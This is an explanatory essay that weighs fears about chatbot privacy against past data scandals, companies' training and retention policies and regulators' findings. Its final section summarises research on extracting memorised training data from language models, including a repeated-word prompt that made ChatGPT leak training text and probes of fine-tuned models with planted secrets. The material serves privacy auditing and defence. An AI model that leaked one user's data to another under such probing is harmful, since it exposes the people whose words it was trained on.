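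In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance. One was a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. Others described how the agency obtained emails and other content from internet companies under the 2008 law that the *Clapper* plaintiffs had challenged. The Supreme Court had dismissed the plaintiffs' fears as speculative only four months earlier. According to a court opinion declassified that summer, the agency collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law. Nobody established that the plaintiffs' own messages were among them, so the justices may have been right about those individuals, but the surveillance was real and very large.

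This fear was right about scale, but harm to most people is harder to identify. In 2014 the government's privacy oversight board reported no significant intentional misuse in the rule violations it examined. It also knew of no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The agency's inspector general had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 of staff deliberately misusing surveillance systems, several to spy on lovers or former partners. Some came to light only because the staff confessed during lie-detector tests, which suggests there were others.

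In 2015 an appeals court ruled the phone records programme unlawful and Congress ended bulk collection in that form. No agency paid a penalty. The disclosures changed some companies' behaviour. AT&T published its first report on government demands for customer data only after pressure in 2013, according to the online magazine The Bold Italic.

### Four scandals at companies

In early 2006 Americans worried that the government would obtain their web searches, because the Justice Department had demanded search data from several companies and only Google had resisted in court. That August AOL's research department published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for academics to study, replacing each name with a number. *The New York Times* soon used the searches listed under one number to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL withdrew the file within days, but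 others had copied it. The chief technology officer resigned, two employees lost their jobs and the company later settled a lawsuit for up to $5 million. People had been right that a log of searches was dangerous, but this one became public because AOL released it, not because the government demanded it. Journalists publicly identified very few of the 650,000 users, although anyone with a copy could have identified others in private.

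After Google launched Street View in 2007, people feared that its photographs of streets would show them somewhere embarrassing. Google began blurring faces, and in Germany about 244,000 households asked the company to blur their homes. The cars taking the photographs were also recording fragments of what people sent over unprotected Wi-Fi networks, including whole emails and passwords. Google first denied this, then admitted it in May 2010 after a German regulator asked to inspect the data. It called the recording a mistake and said it had never used the material in any product. The Federal Communications Commission found that the engineer responsible had told colleagues about it, and fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the investigation. In 2013 Google paid $7 million to 38 states and the District of Columbia. The recording was a more serious intrusion than the photographs the public had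 worried about, and people on the street could not see it happening. No one has shown that it led to fraud or blackmail.

The Cambridge Analytica affair was closer to what critics had predicted. In 2009 Canada's privacy commissioner warned that Facebook gave the makers of outside apps too much access to its users' information. Castro was less alarmed, and ITIF (2011) published his statement that "the sky is not falling" and that the vast majority of organisations online did not abuse consumer data. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, paid people to take a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app, which also collected data on their friends. Facebook later estimated that he could have obtained data on 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for US election campaigns.

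Castro's statement may even have been correct, since most organisations weren't doing this. But one company with enough users can harm tens of millions of people even if the others behave well. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, less than a month's revenue, and the company later agreed to pay users $725 million. Fears about access to the data proved true. Many people also believed that the data had swung elections, but nobody has demonstrated that, and the UK's privacy regulator concluded in 2020 that the consultancy's methods were mostly standard.

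Smart speakers revived an old fear of being recorded at home. According to Grady and Castro, *The New York Times* warned in 1878 that the phonograph would make people afraid to speak freely in their own homes. Many owners of Amazon's Echo, which went on sale in 2014, suspected that it recorded everything. It was designed to send recordings to Amazon only after someone said its name, but false triggers were common. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to some of these recordings and improve the software. Belgian journalists then obtained more than 1,000 recordings from a Google contractor and found that 153 came from accidental activations. *The Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors had overheard medical consultations, drug deals and couples having sex.

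The fear of constant recording was therefore mostly false, but strangers did hear some recordings. Apple suspended its human review programme, apologised and began asking for permission. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing. Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over its failure to delete children's recordings. The embarrassment of 2019 is probably part of the reason chatbot companies now warn users about human reviewers.

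### When the alarm changes the outcome

Roberson sued the flour company over her portrait and lost. In 1902 New York's highest court held that the common law contained no right to privacy, and one of its judges suggested that others might take the picture as a compliment. Newspapers were furious, and in 1903 the state legislature banned the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without written consent. The journalist Lakshmi Gandhi describes this as the first state law on the right to privacy. Whiskey adverts with Peck's face appeared in 1904, but the photographer who sold her portrait worked in Iowa, which had no such law. Nearly every other state eventually recognised a similar right. Today a company that put a stranger's face on a flour bag could expect to lose in court, which is partly why people no longer worry about it.

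Public alarm also stopped an entire project, the National Data Center, which President Johnson's administration proposed in 1965 to combine federal databases. One magazine warned that any snooper with a computer could find out whether you were seeing a psychiatrist. After four congressional hearings and a public outcry, the government had abandoned the idea by 1970. The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, an extract from a book by the media scholar Jennifer Holt, calls this a pyrrhic victory. Congress had worried almost exclusively about the state, and the Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal records but not companies. Companies then collected far more data than Johnson's officials had planned to. A 2025 paper from the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights argues that campaigners lost the fight for strong privacy law in the mid-1970s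 and never regained the power to win it.

Henwood's argument treats harm after an alarm as evidence that the alarm was right, and the absence of harm as evidence that it worked, so no outcome could count against the argument. Testing it requires separate evidence that somebody was about to do the feared thing and stopped because of the protest. Such evidence exists for Walmart's shelf, the Benetton trial and the data centre, but not for the bans on compulsory implants, because there is little sign that any state was planning to implant its citizens. Some remedies had no visible effect, including the wiretapping law of 1934, which went unused, and a federal ban on bugging devices in the 1960s.

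Sceptics therefore cannot treat a harmless outcome after a successful protest as evidence that the protest was unnecessary. They can fairly reply to people who oppose a technology outright that cameras, speakers and RFID all stayed in use after the alarms, in several cases under better rules, and that their users would not want to give them up.

Some of the worst outcomes came from uses that hardly anyone had predicted. AOL turned its users' searches into a research dataset, political campaigns used data from a personality quiz, and insurers raised people's prices using a feature that scored their driving. Customers who sent saliva to the genetic testing company 23andMe did not expect their data to end up in a bankruptcy sale. People who warned in advance often predicted correctly that a large store of personal data would attract some new use, even though they were wrong about which one.

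That general warning is easy to defend because it is vague, but a person can't do much with it. Regulators and companies can do more, because limiting how long companies keep data reduces every secondary use, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### What carries over to chatbots

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so a privacy scandal involving AI chatbots has had about four years to surface. Earlier privacy scandals took very different amounts of time to come to light.

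| Practice | Began | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies gave intelligence agencies copies of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | Congressional and press investigations |
| Phone companies gave the NSA call records in bulk | 2001 | 2006 in the press, 2013 with documents | Anonymous sources, then Snowden |
| AOL published searches | 2006 | Within days | Bloggers noticed the file |
| Google's cars recorded Wi-Fi traffic | 2007 | 2010 | A regulator asked to see the data |
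| Kogan's app collected Facebook data | 2014 | 2015, widely in 2018 | Journalists and a whistleblower |
| Amazon staff listened to Echo recordings | 2014 or later | 2019 | Workers spoke to journalists |

Only three of the six practices in the table became public within four years of starting. If that is a guide, a hidden misuse that began when ChatGPT launched would have about an even chance of being public by now. Someone who initially put the chance of such misuse at 20% should lower it to about 11% after four years without any sign of it. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the table leaves out practices that are still secret and a company could have started misusing data after 2022.

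Four of the five fears about chatbots have clear precedents: AOL for the exposure of logs, Ring and Amazon's Echo for staff who watch or listen, Shamrock for government access, and General Motors for commercial exploitation. Extraction has none, since no earlier product could absorb one customer's words and repeat them to another. The four precedents show that large, reputable companies do such things, though most people may be unaffected, as in 1955, when nobody eavesdropped on most telephone calls. They do not give a rate, because nobody has counted the companies that held similar data for years without misusing it.

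Chatbots differ from cameras in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. A Kodak's pictures stayed with its owner, but a chatbot provider holds all its users' logs in one place, so a single bad decision can affect all of them, as at Facebook. People also type things into a chatbot that they would never say in public. AOL's users revealed who they were through searches of a few words each, while the warehouse worker's question about lithium includes a drug, a doctor's decision and an employer in a single message.

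Another difference that favours the sceptics is that chatbot providers started out under laws and expectations created by earlier scandals, and journalists and regulators now know where to look. The public will probably worry less as chatbots become familiar, whatever happens to the chat logs, so a fall in anxiety over the next few years will be poor evidence that the fears were groundless. The practices that a company's terms and settings allow are a better clue. Facebook's settings allowed apps to collect data on users' friends, and Amazon's terms were vague enough to cover human listeners, long before either practice became a scandal.

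## What the companies' own rules allow, and what regulators have found

Companies publish their rules for users' data, so outsiders can read them without a leak or a lawsuit. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the rules of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to notices and help pages, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find any other documents. They collected 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

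The team read them by hand and sorted the passages under headings taken mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the United States. The Act allows companies to collect personal data but requires them to disclose what they collect and why. It also gives Californians the right to see, correct and delete their data and to stop its sale.

### What six companies permit themselves

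King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on their users' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose privacy policies do not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where the company tells users that it may keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models".

The researchers also concluded that four of the six companies apparently train on children's chats. Google did so only if a user aged 13 to 18 opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts and did not mention treating their chats differently, so the researchers inferred that these companies trained on those chats too. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, since one of its tables lists the company as not accepting teenagers. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded their chats from training. Anthropic barred anyone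 under 18 but did not check ages at sign-up.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely, though on different terms. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, whereas Meta keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", which sets no definite time limit. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36 months, but kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them. All six companies appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely for safety investigations or quality checks.

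Microsoft and Meta also combined chats with data from their other products. Microsoft trained on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its adverts. Meta trained on posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

A study of this kind can establish what a company has reserved the right to do, but not whether or how often the company does it, much less whether anyone was harmed. Companies write "may" to keep their options open, and a lawyer drafting a policy has good reason to claim broader rights than the engineers will use. The documents can also leave out protections. In the documents King and colleagues read, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and other personal details from chats before training, but Canadian investigators later established that OpenAI had been filtering chats too.

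The table combines the study's findings with later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rows for the other four companies describe their terms as of May 2025.

| Provider | Trains on personal chats by default | Opt-out | Exceptions and additions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT), 2026 | Yes | Yes | Can still use chats that the user rates and some cybersecurity sessions; separate controls for voice and coding | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
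| Anthropic (Claude), autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | Can still use chats that the user sends as feedback or that safety systems flag | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Google (Gemini), May 2025 | Yes | Yes, but no clear route | Teenagers' chats only if they opt in | 18 months by default; three years for reviewed chats |
| Microsoft (Copilot), May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Leaves out uploaded documents and users under 18; adds Bing, MSN and advertising data | Not indefinite |
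| Meta (Meta AI), May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | Adds posts, photos and captions | No fixed limit |
| Amazon (Nova), May 2025 | Apparently | Not specified | Main policies do not mention AI training | Indefinite for at least some chats |

King and colleagues found that companies typically leave business customers' data out of training, as OpenAI does. They call this a two-tiered system, in which consumers have to ask for a protection that organisations get automatically. This also suggests what informed buyers want, since a company's lawyers read the terms before signing and most individuals don't.

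### Terms that keep changing

Companies can change their privacy policies within months. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 74 successive versions of providers' privacy policies up to August 2025, collected from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The sample covers 11 providers in five countries, including DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. For Google and Meta, it includes only documents about AI, because their main policies cover each company's whole business.

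A program compared each sentence with the most similar one in the previous version of the policy, and two of the researchers sorted the 3,463 edits it identified by subject. Most edits added text, and they were concentrated in the passages on what the company itself collects and on particular countries or groups of users. The policies were about 54% longer than those for ordinary software, took a college reading level to understand and were full of vague wording.

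Companies often rewrote their policies when they launched a product. Pressure from regulators also led to changes, usually after a delay. Tao and colleagues inferred these causes by comparing the dates of the edits with a timeline of events, so some launches and rewrites may have coincided by chance.

The study shows that policy versions don't last long. OpenAI published 22 between February 2021 and June 2025, roughly one every two and a half months. The number of edits doesn't measure how much privacy users lost, because a new sentence may disclose an old practice or give users a new right. King and colleagues add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the subsidiary pages, where they put much of the detail on AI. The fear that terms may change after a user has typed something is therefore well supported, although few of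 the changes matter as much as the one Anthropic made in 2025.

### Anthropic's change of 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other five companies, had a policy of training on a consumer's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published that August, ended this policy for the Free, Pro and Max plans and for Claude Code, its programming tool, when used from those accounts. Workplace, government, education and API customers kept their existing terms.

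New users would choose a setting when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up and, after 8 October, had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The training switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who accepted the new terms without changing it agreed to training. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, and King and colleagues described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Asking every user is more open than leaving a switch in a settings menu, as OpenAI does, but Anthropic also knew that people in a hurry would leave the switch on.

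At the same time, Anthropic extended how long it keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. The longer period applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Users who refused stayed on 30 days. Anthropic also keeps feedback that users submit about replies for five years, whatever their setting. Even if a user opts out, the company can train on this feedback and on chats that its safety systems flag for review.

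Anthropic said the chats would help later models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It said keeping them for five years would support model development and safety improvements. It also said that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data and does not sell users' data.

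### What five years of storage adds

Five years is about 61 times as long as 30 days. If people use a chatbot at a constant rate, a company that deletes chats after five years will eventually hold about 61 times as many as it would if it deleted them after 30 days, and a thief who copied everything would get that much more.

That figure is an upper estimate for Anthropic as a whole. If 80% of users leave training on and the rest turn it off, the combined store holds about 49 times as much as under the old rule. Growth in use lowers the ratio further because older years contain fewer chats. If use doubles every year, a five-year store holds about 17.5 times as much as a 30-day one. The store also takes five years to fill, so the full difference will not exist until late 2030.

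Longer retention raises N, because the store includes people who stopped using the service years ago. It also raises s, because a thief can piece together several years of a person's illnesses, jobs and quarrels. It hardly affects p, the chance of a breach, although King and colleagues point out that a big store of chats is a more valuable target. If the warehouse worker had asked Claude about lithium in November 2025 with the switch on, the question could still be in the store in November 2030, when the worker may have a different employer and not remember asking.

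The calculation does not work for ChatGPT, which has no limit on how long it keeps chats. A person who never deletes anything can build up a longer record there than Anthropic's five years. Refusing training shortens retention on Claude but not on ChatGPT, so someone who mainly fears a leak can reduce the risk by deleting old ChatGPT chats and refusing training on Claude.

### The case for using the chats, and Canada's test of it

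Providers can make a reasonable case for these practices. OpenAI argues that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, safer and better at answering a particular user's questions. Microsoft says that diverse conversations teach its models about regional languages and cultural references. Users who worry about snooping also benefit if training improves the detectors that flag chats, because fewer false alarms mean that human reviewers see fewer innocent chats.

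The safety argument supports storing chats for a short time better than storing them for five years. OpenAI's 30-day limit on temporary chats suggests that a month is enough for most routine checks. King and colleagues also noticed that the companies' appeals for training data leave out the risks. OpenAI, for example, labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone" and adds a line about making ChatGPT better for the user and everybody else. The researchers see this as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing.

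Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta spent three years investigating OpenAI. They questioned the company in writing, interviewed its staff in San Francisco and tested ChatGPT in their laboratory. Their full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), partly explains what the company did with chats, which Willison tried and failed to find out in 2023.

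OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT, almost entirely on public web pages. It used only a subset of users' chats, in the next stage, fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to converse well and follow instructions. OpenAI separated these chats from users' accounts, ran them through another company's filter to remove certain identifiers, and told the employees and contractors who reviewed them to exclude anything containing personal information.

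The regulators accepted that these steps reduced the risk but found that they left sensitive material in. The filter did not remove a person's opinions or characteristics, which can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, so it might have deleted the warehouse worker's name but left the mention of lithium.

The regulators agreed with OpenAI on the central question. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), all four accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. But they called the company's scraping of the public web overbroad. Sceptics about chatbot privacy rarely cite the finding on chats, although it comes from officials who had seen OpenAI's evidence and had no reason to favour the company.

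The regulators nevertheless found that OpenAI had broken the law on consent. OpenAI argued that people who type into ChatGPT after seeing its notices have given implied consent, meaning consent inferred from their actions. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan authorities held that the company needed express consent, a clear yes to this particular use, because chats can be sensitive and few people in 2022 expected a company to train on them or have staff read them. OpenAI showed its notice once, when a user created an account. People using the free web version without an account saw it only after sending their first message.

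In 2026 the federal commissioner accepted implied consent for OpenAI's current models because a new filter catches more kinds of personal detail, OpenAI promised clearer notices, and the public now has a basic understanding of how companies train AI. That last reason will trouble anyone who thinks people can get used to a bad practice. OpenAI trained on chats without proper consent for long enough that users came to expect it, and that expectation now helps make it lawful. The commissioner did have other grounds, and OpenAI had retired both of the older models in question. The test results showing how well the new filter works came from OpenAI.

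Quebec's regulator disagreed about the default and held that training must be off until the user turns it on. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required technology companies to set privacy settings to the most protective level without any action by the user. OpenAI argued that the training switch is not a privacy setting because it governs use within the company, not disclosure to others, but the regulator rejected this. The regulator lists the consent issue as unresolved, as do British Columbia and Alberta, which object mainly to the scraped web pages.

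The investigation also found that OpenAI had released the models before finishing a formal policy on retention and deletion. The company disputes most of the findings, but it has since adopted such a policy and agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments. The regulators examined seven questions, on matters such as consent, accuracy and access. They did not examine whether staff had opened chats without permission, so the report is no evidence either way on that.

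### How much an opt-out covers

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training. The regulators thought this was weak evidence that people didn't mind. People who don't know that a company trains on their chats will not look for a way to stop it. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through ChatGPT's settings also had to give up their chat history, which the regulators classed as a deceptive design. Users could keep their history only by opting out through a form or by writing to the company. For a time, some people who used ChatGPT without an account in a phone's web browser had no opt-out switch at all. OpenAI said it had fixed this fault in November 2025.

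Today, switching training off protects a user less than the switch's label suggests. It covers only new conversations, so switching training off after asking about the lithium does not exclude that question. OpenAI may still train on an entire conversation if the user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved people access for sensitive cybersecurity work, to strengthen its safeguards against misuse. Voice conversations have their own setting, as does the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collects from a programmer's files and systems. Someone who is not signed in has to switch training off in each browser.

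Most people will never use Daybreak, but almost anybody might click thumbs down on a bad answer about their medicine. OpenAI discloses this exception on its help page, but someone angry at a poor reply is unlikely to read it before clicking.

These gaps support the fear that even a careful user's chats may end up in training data. They don't show that anything bad follows. That depends on whether a model can repeat what it has learned and on who reads the chats along the way.

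### Europe's one fine, and what happened to it

Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to act. In March 2023, ten days after the bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Access resumed after OpenAI agreed to a list of changes. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes the main finding, that OpenAI had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, by training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The authority also faulted the company for poor transparency, for failing to report the bug and for not checking users' ages, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

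On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision. The ruling concerned only jurisdiction, one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal (PPC Land, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company that operates across Europe and has an establishment there answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary and became the lead authority. The judge held that Italy then had to hand over any unfinished case, and it did not finish this one until November 2024.

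The annulment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI, and the fine no longer proves that the company broke the law. Tao and colleagues, writing before the judgment, cite the fine as an example of enforcement, as do many older articles. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary whose author had thought the fine disproportionately high, still describes the underlying breaches as "difficult to contest on the merits". Other European authorities opened investigations in 2023 but never published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Those with pending cases passed them to Ireland.

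This record is weak evidence that the companies have followed the rules, because European regulators rarely fine anyone. PPC Land reports that about 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. One complaint about Meta waited nearly seven years before a court ordered the Irish regulator to investigate it. With odds and delays like these, a company would probably have no fine after four years whether or not it had broken the rules.

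Regulators changed more through pressure than through penalties. Within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a new privacy notice, added an age check and offered an opt-out from training. The commentary's author believes that none of this would have happened voluntarily. That may go too far, since the Canadian report dates OpenAI's first opt-out form to February 2023, before the ban. But the opt-out switch in ChatGPT's settings appeared in April, while Italy was negotiating. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. It also went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned public posts, so they are only indirect evidence about private chats.

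Italy has continued to act alone. Its ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026. In July it fined the American company behind Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, €158,000. The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *AI* that the authority had found an inadequate privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weak protection for children. The fine is small, and the breaches again concern what the company told people and how it prepared. There was no reported finding that it had exploited anyone's chats.

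### The American remedy

The Federal Trade Commission has gone further than the European authorities in one respect, by ordering companies to delete both the personal data they had improperly used and the algorithms they had built with it. According to King and colleagues, it had done this to three companies by 2025: Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app; the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health data; and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in its shops.

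Deleting the algorithm matters because OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot currently make a model unlearn a particular person's information. When someone proves that a detail is about them, the company stops ChatGPT from displaying it and filters it out of later training runs. An order to destroy the model would be a far stronger remedy, and a very expensive one for a system with hundreds of millions of users. The Commission had not brought a privacy case against any large developer of language models when King and colleagues wrote, so nobody knows whether it would seek such an order.

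The three orders show that American law can restrict training on personal data even when nobody has lost money, contrary to one sceptical claim. They don't show that chatbot providers have done what Everalbum or Rite Aid did. Still, a provider that trained on chats after promising not to would be taking a considerable risk, which gives some support to Willison's view that the large companies are probably keeping that particular promise.

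### Promises and sealed machines

Nearly every protection so far is a promise. A company that stores a chat and promises not to train on it, or to delete it in 30 days, still has the chat in the meantime. The protection depends on the company being honest, competent and free to keep its promise. A court can prevent it from doing so, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

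Some services rely on technical limits instead. The simplest is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on one's own computer. The question about lithium then never leaves the worker's machine. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, says it keeps no logs for its chatbot. Users have to trust this promise because they can't see Proton's servers, but if the company keeps it, there are no logs to leak.

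Tinfoil, which King and colleagues also cite, processes chats inside secure hardware enclaves. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so neither the people who run the server nor a hacker who controls it can read what is inside. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software running there. The user's device compares this with the fingerprint of the code the company has published and sends the message only if the two match, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.

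An enclave doesn't stop the published code from saving a copy of each chat, so somebody competent has to read the code. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into earlier designs. But outsiders can test the code and the chip, unlike a statement in a privacy policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping chats helps them train their models and catch criminals. Sealed processing stops a provider from reading chats, so it can't train on them and has a harder time spotting criminals. OpenAI's 2026 design for business customers searches for abuse while only the customer holds the keys, which suggests that sealed processing may hinder detection less than providers once assumed. Training, however, still requires the company to be able to read the chats.

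## Can one user's words come out of the model to someone else?

Outsiders can test whether a model will reveal private text by questioning it, and researchers have repeatedly made language models reveal such text in the laboratory. These results show that extraction is possible, but they give much less reason to expect that a stranger will get the warehouse worker's lithium question out of ChatGPT.

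### How a model comes to store a sentence

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The training software computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p was 0.001, it is about 6.9. The software adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

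During training, a model learns to predict most tokens from patterns that many texts share, such as grammar and common facts. It can't predict a phone number this way, because nothing in the surrounding text indicates the digits, so it has to memorise the number. Details that a model can only memorise are often the ones that identify a person. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to supply a portal number for each of many invented job applicants. When a simple rule linked the number to the applicant's file, the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to find, they memorised each number with the applicant's name and ID instead.

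Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model may have memorised a text even if nobody can extract it.

### How researchers test for it

The simplest test is to type the start of a text and see whether the model continues it word for word. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a shorter one may be a coincidence. A match is also weak evidence if the prompt supplied the text, as when someone asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence. Cooper criticises a paper that reported that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, because its count included matches of only five words. People planning copyright lawsuits had already asked Cooper about the paper.

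A phone number or a drug name is far shorter than 37 words. To test whether a model reveals short secrets, researchers plant invented ones in the training data, train the model and then try to extract them. An invented email address exists nowhere else, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a guess.

A membership test checks only whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model gives the text a higher probability than some reference would. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train two models on separate halves of the data and compute, for each token, log p(target model) − log p(reference model). If the model that saw a patient's record gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.01, the difference is log 50, or about 3.9. A successful test can do harm by itself if the data came from, say, a psychiatric clinic, but it does not mean that anyone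 can recover the record.

### What came out of GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large volume of text, then used membership tests to pick out the passages it had probably copied from its training data (recounted in Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*). Some of the passages contained people's contact details.

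Two years later Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from models whose weights are public. ChatGPT was harder to attack because OpenAI had trained it to answer questions rather than continue whatever text it received. Nasr's team found that asking it to repeat one word forever could break this behaviour. It then produced training data 150 times as often as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The same work describes a later study in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles.

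These attacks recovered text from the web. Nasr's team could confirm a match only by finding the passage in a public collection, so they would not have recognised a private chat. For the early ChatGPT models, OpenAI used chats only in fine-tuning, so experiments on data from that stage are more relevant.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat alignment data from their training. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) is closer to the case of customers' conversations because it tests attacks on bots that companies fine-tune on past dialogues to handle tasks such as bookings. An attacker with no inside knowledge could extract individual details such as names, and at best 67% of the extracted details were genuine. An attacker who already knew part of a customer's record reached 100% in the best case.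 These percentages are the share of the output that was genuine, so an attacker could score 100% after recovering very little of the training data.

### Planted secrets and hospital letters

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often a secret has to appear in training data before a model will reveal it. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, with each of these secrets appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave the models the text before a secret and asked them to fill in the rest.

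Secrets that appeared once almost never came out. From LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, the researchers recovered 16.4% of those that appeared five times, 64.4% at ten times and 94.7% at twenty. From Gemma-3-1B, a Google model of about the same size, they recovered almost none at ten copies and 61.7% at fifty. To check that repetition was the cause, they varied how often the same 50 secrets appeared in another Google model's data. They recovered none at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten.

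The result for secrets that appeared only once in the training data is reassuring but imprecise. The experiment tested 50 secrets in each of three training runs, and failure in all 150 attempts is compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 2%. The experiment also made extraction easy, because it included 35,000 examples that taught the models to pick personal details out of text, and the secrets were the exact answers they had to learn. A chatbot provider has no reason to train a model to recite its users' phone numbers.

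In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, in which personal details appear only in the text the model reads, not in the text it learns to write. The team, at a university hospital in Munich, used 26,306 German discharge letters, among other data. The models read a patient's history and learned to write the follow-up plan. The researchers then gave them the 50 tokens that came before a person's name in a letter.

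After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B supplied the correct name once, the same as before. When the researchers also gave it the first character of the name, correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered only 15 different names both times. A looser count, which accepted any name that appeared anywhere in the letters, rose from 9,638 to 11,754. Most of these matches must have been guesses at common names, since the model produced 9,638 of them before it was trained on the letters. In an eight-billion-weight version of Llama, correct answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

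In the hospital data, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about tenfold. Noor and colleagues overstate this study's support when they cite it as confirming that frequency matters. The two results are compatible if repetition matters most when training rewards the model for producing the secret. Szep's team likewise suspects that a detail's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than how often it appears.

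Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied memorisation during training, using student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Memorisation was worse with fewer examples and with higher learning rates. It also kept growing after the model had stopped improving on new text, until training had lasted roughly ten times as long as needed.

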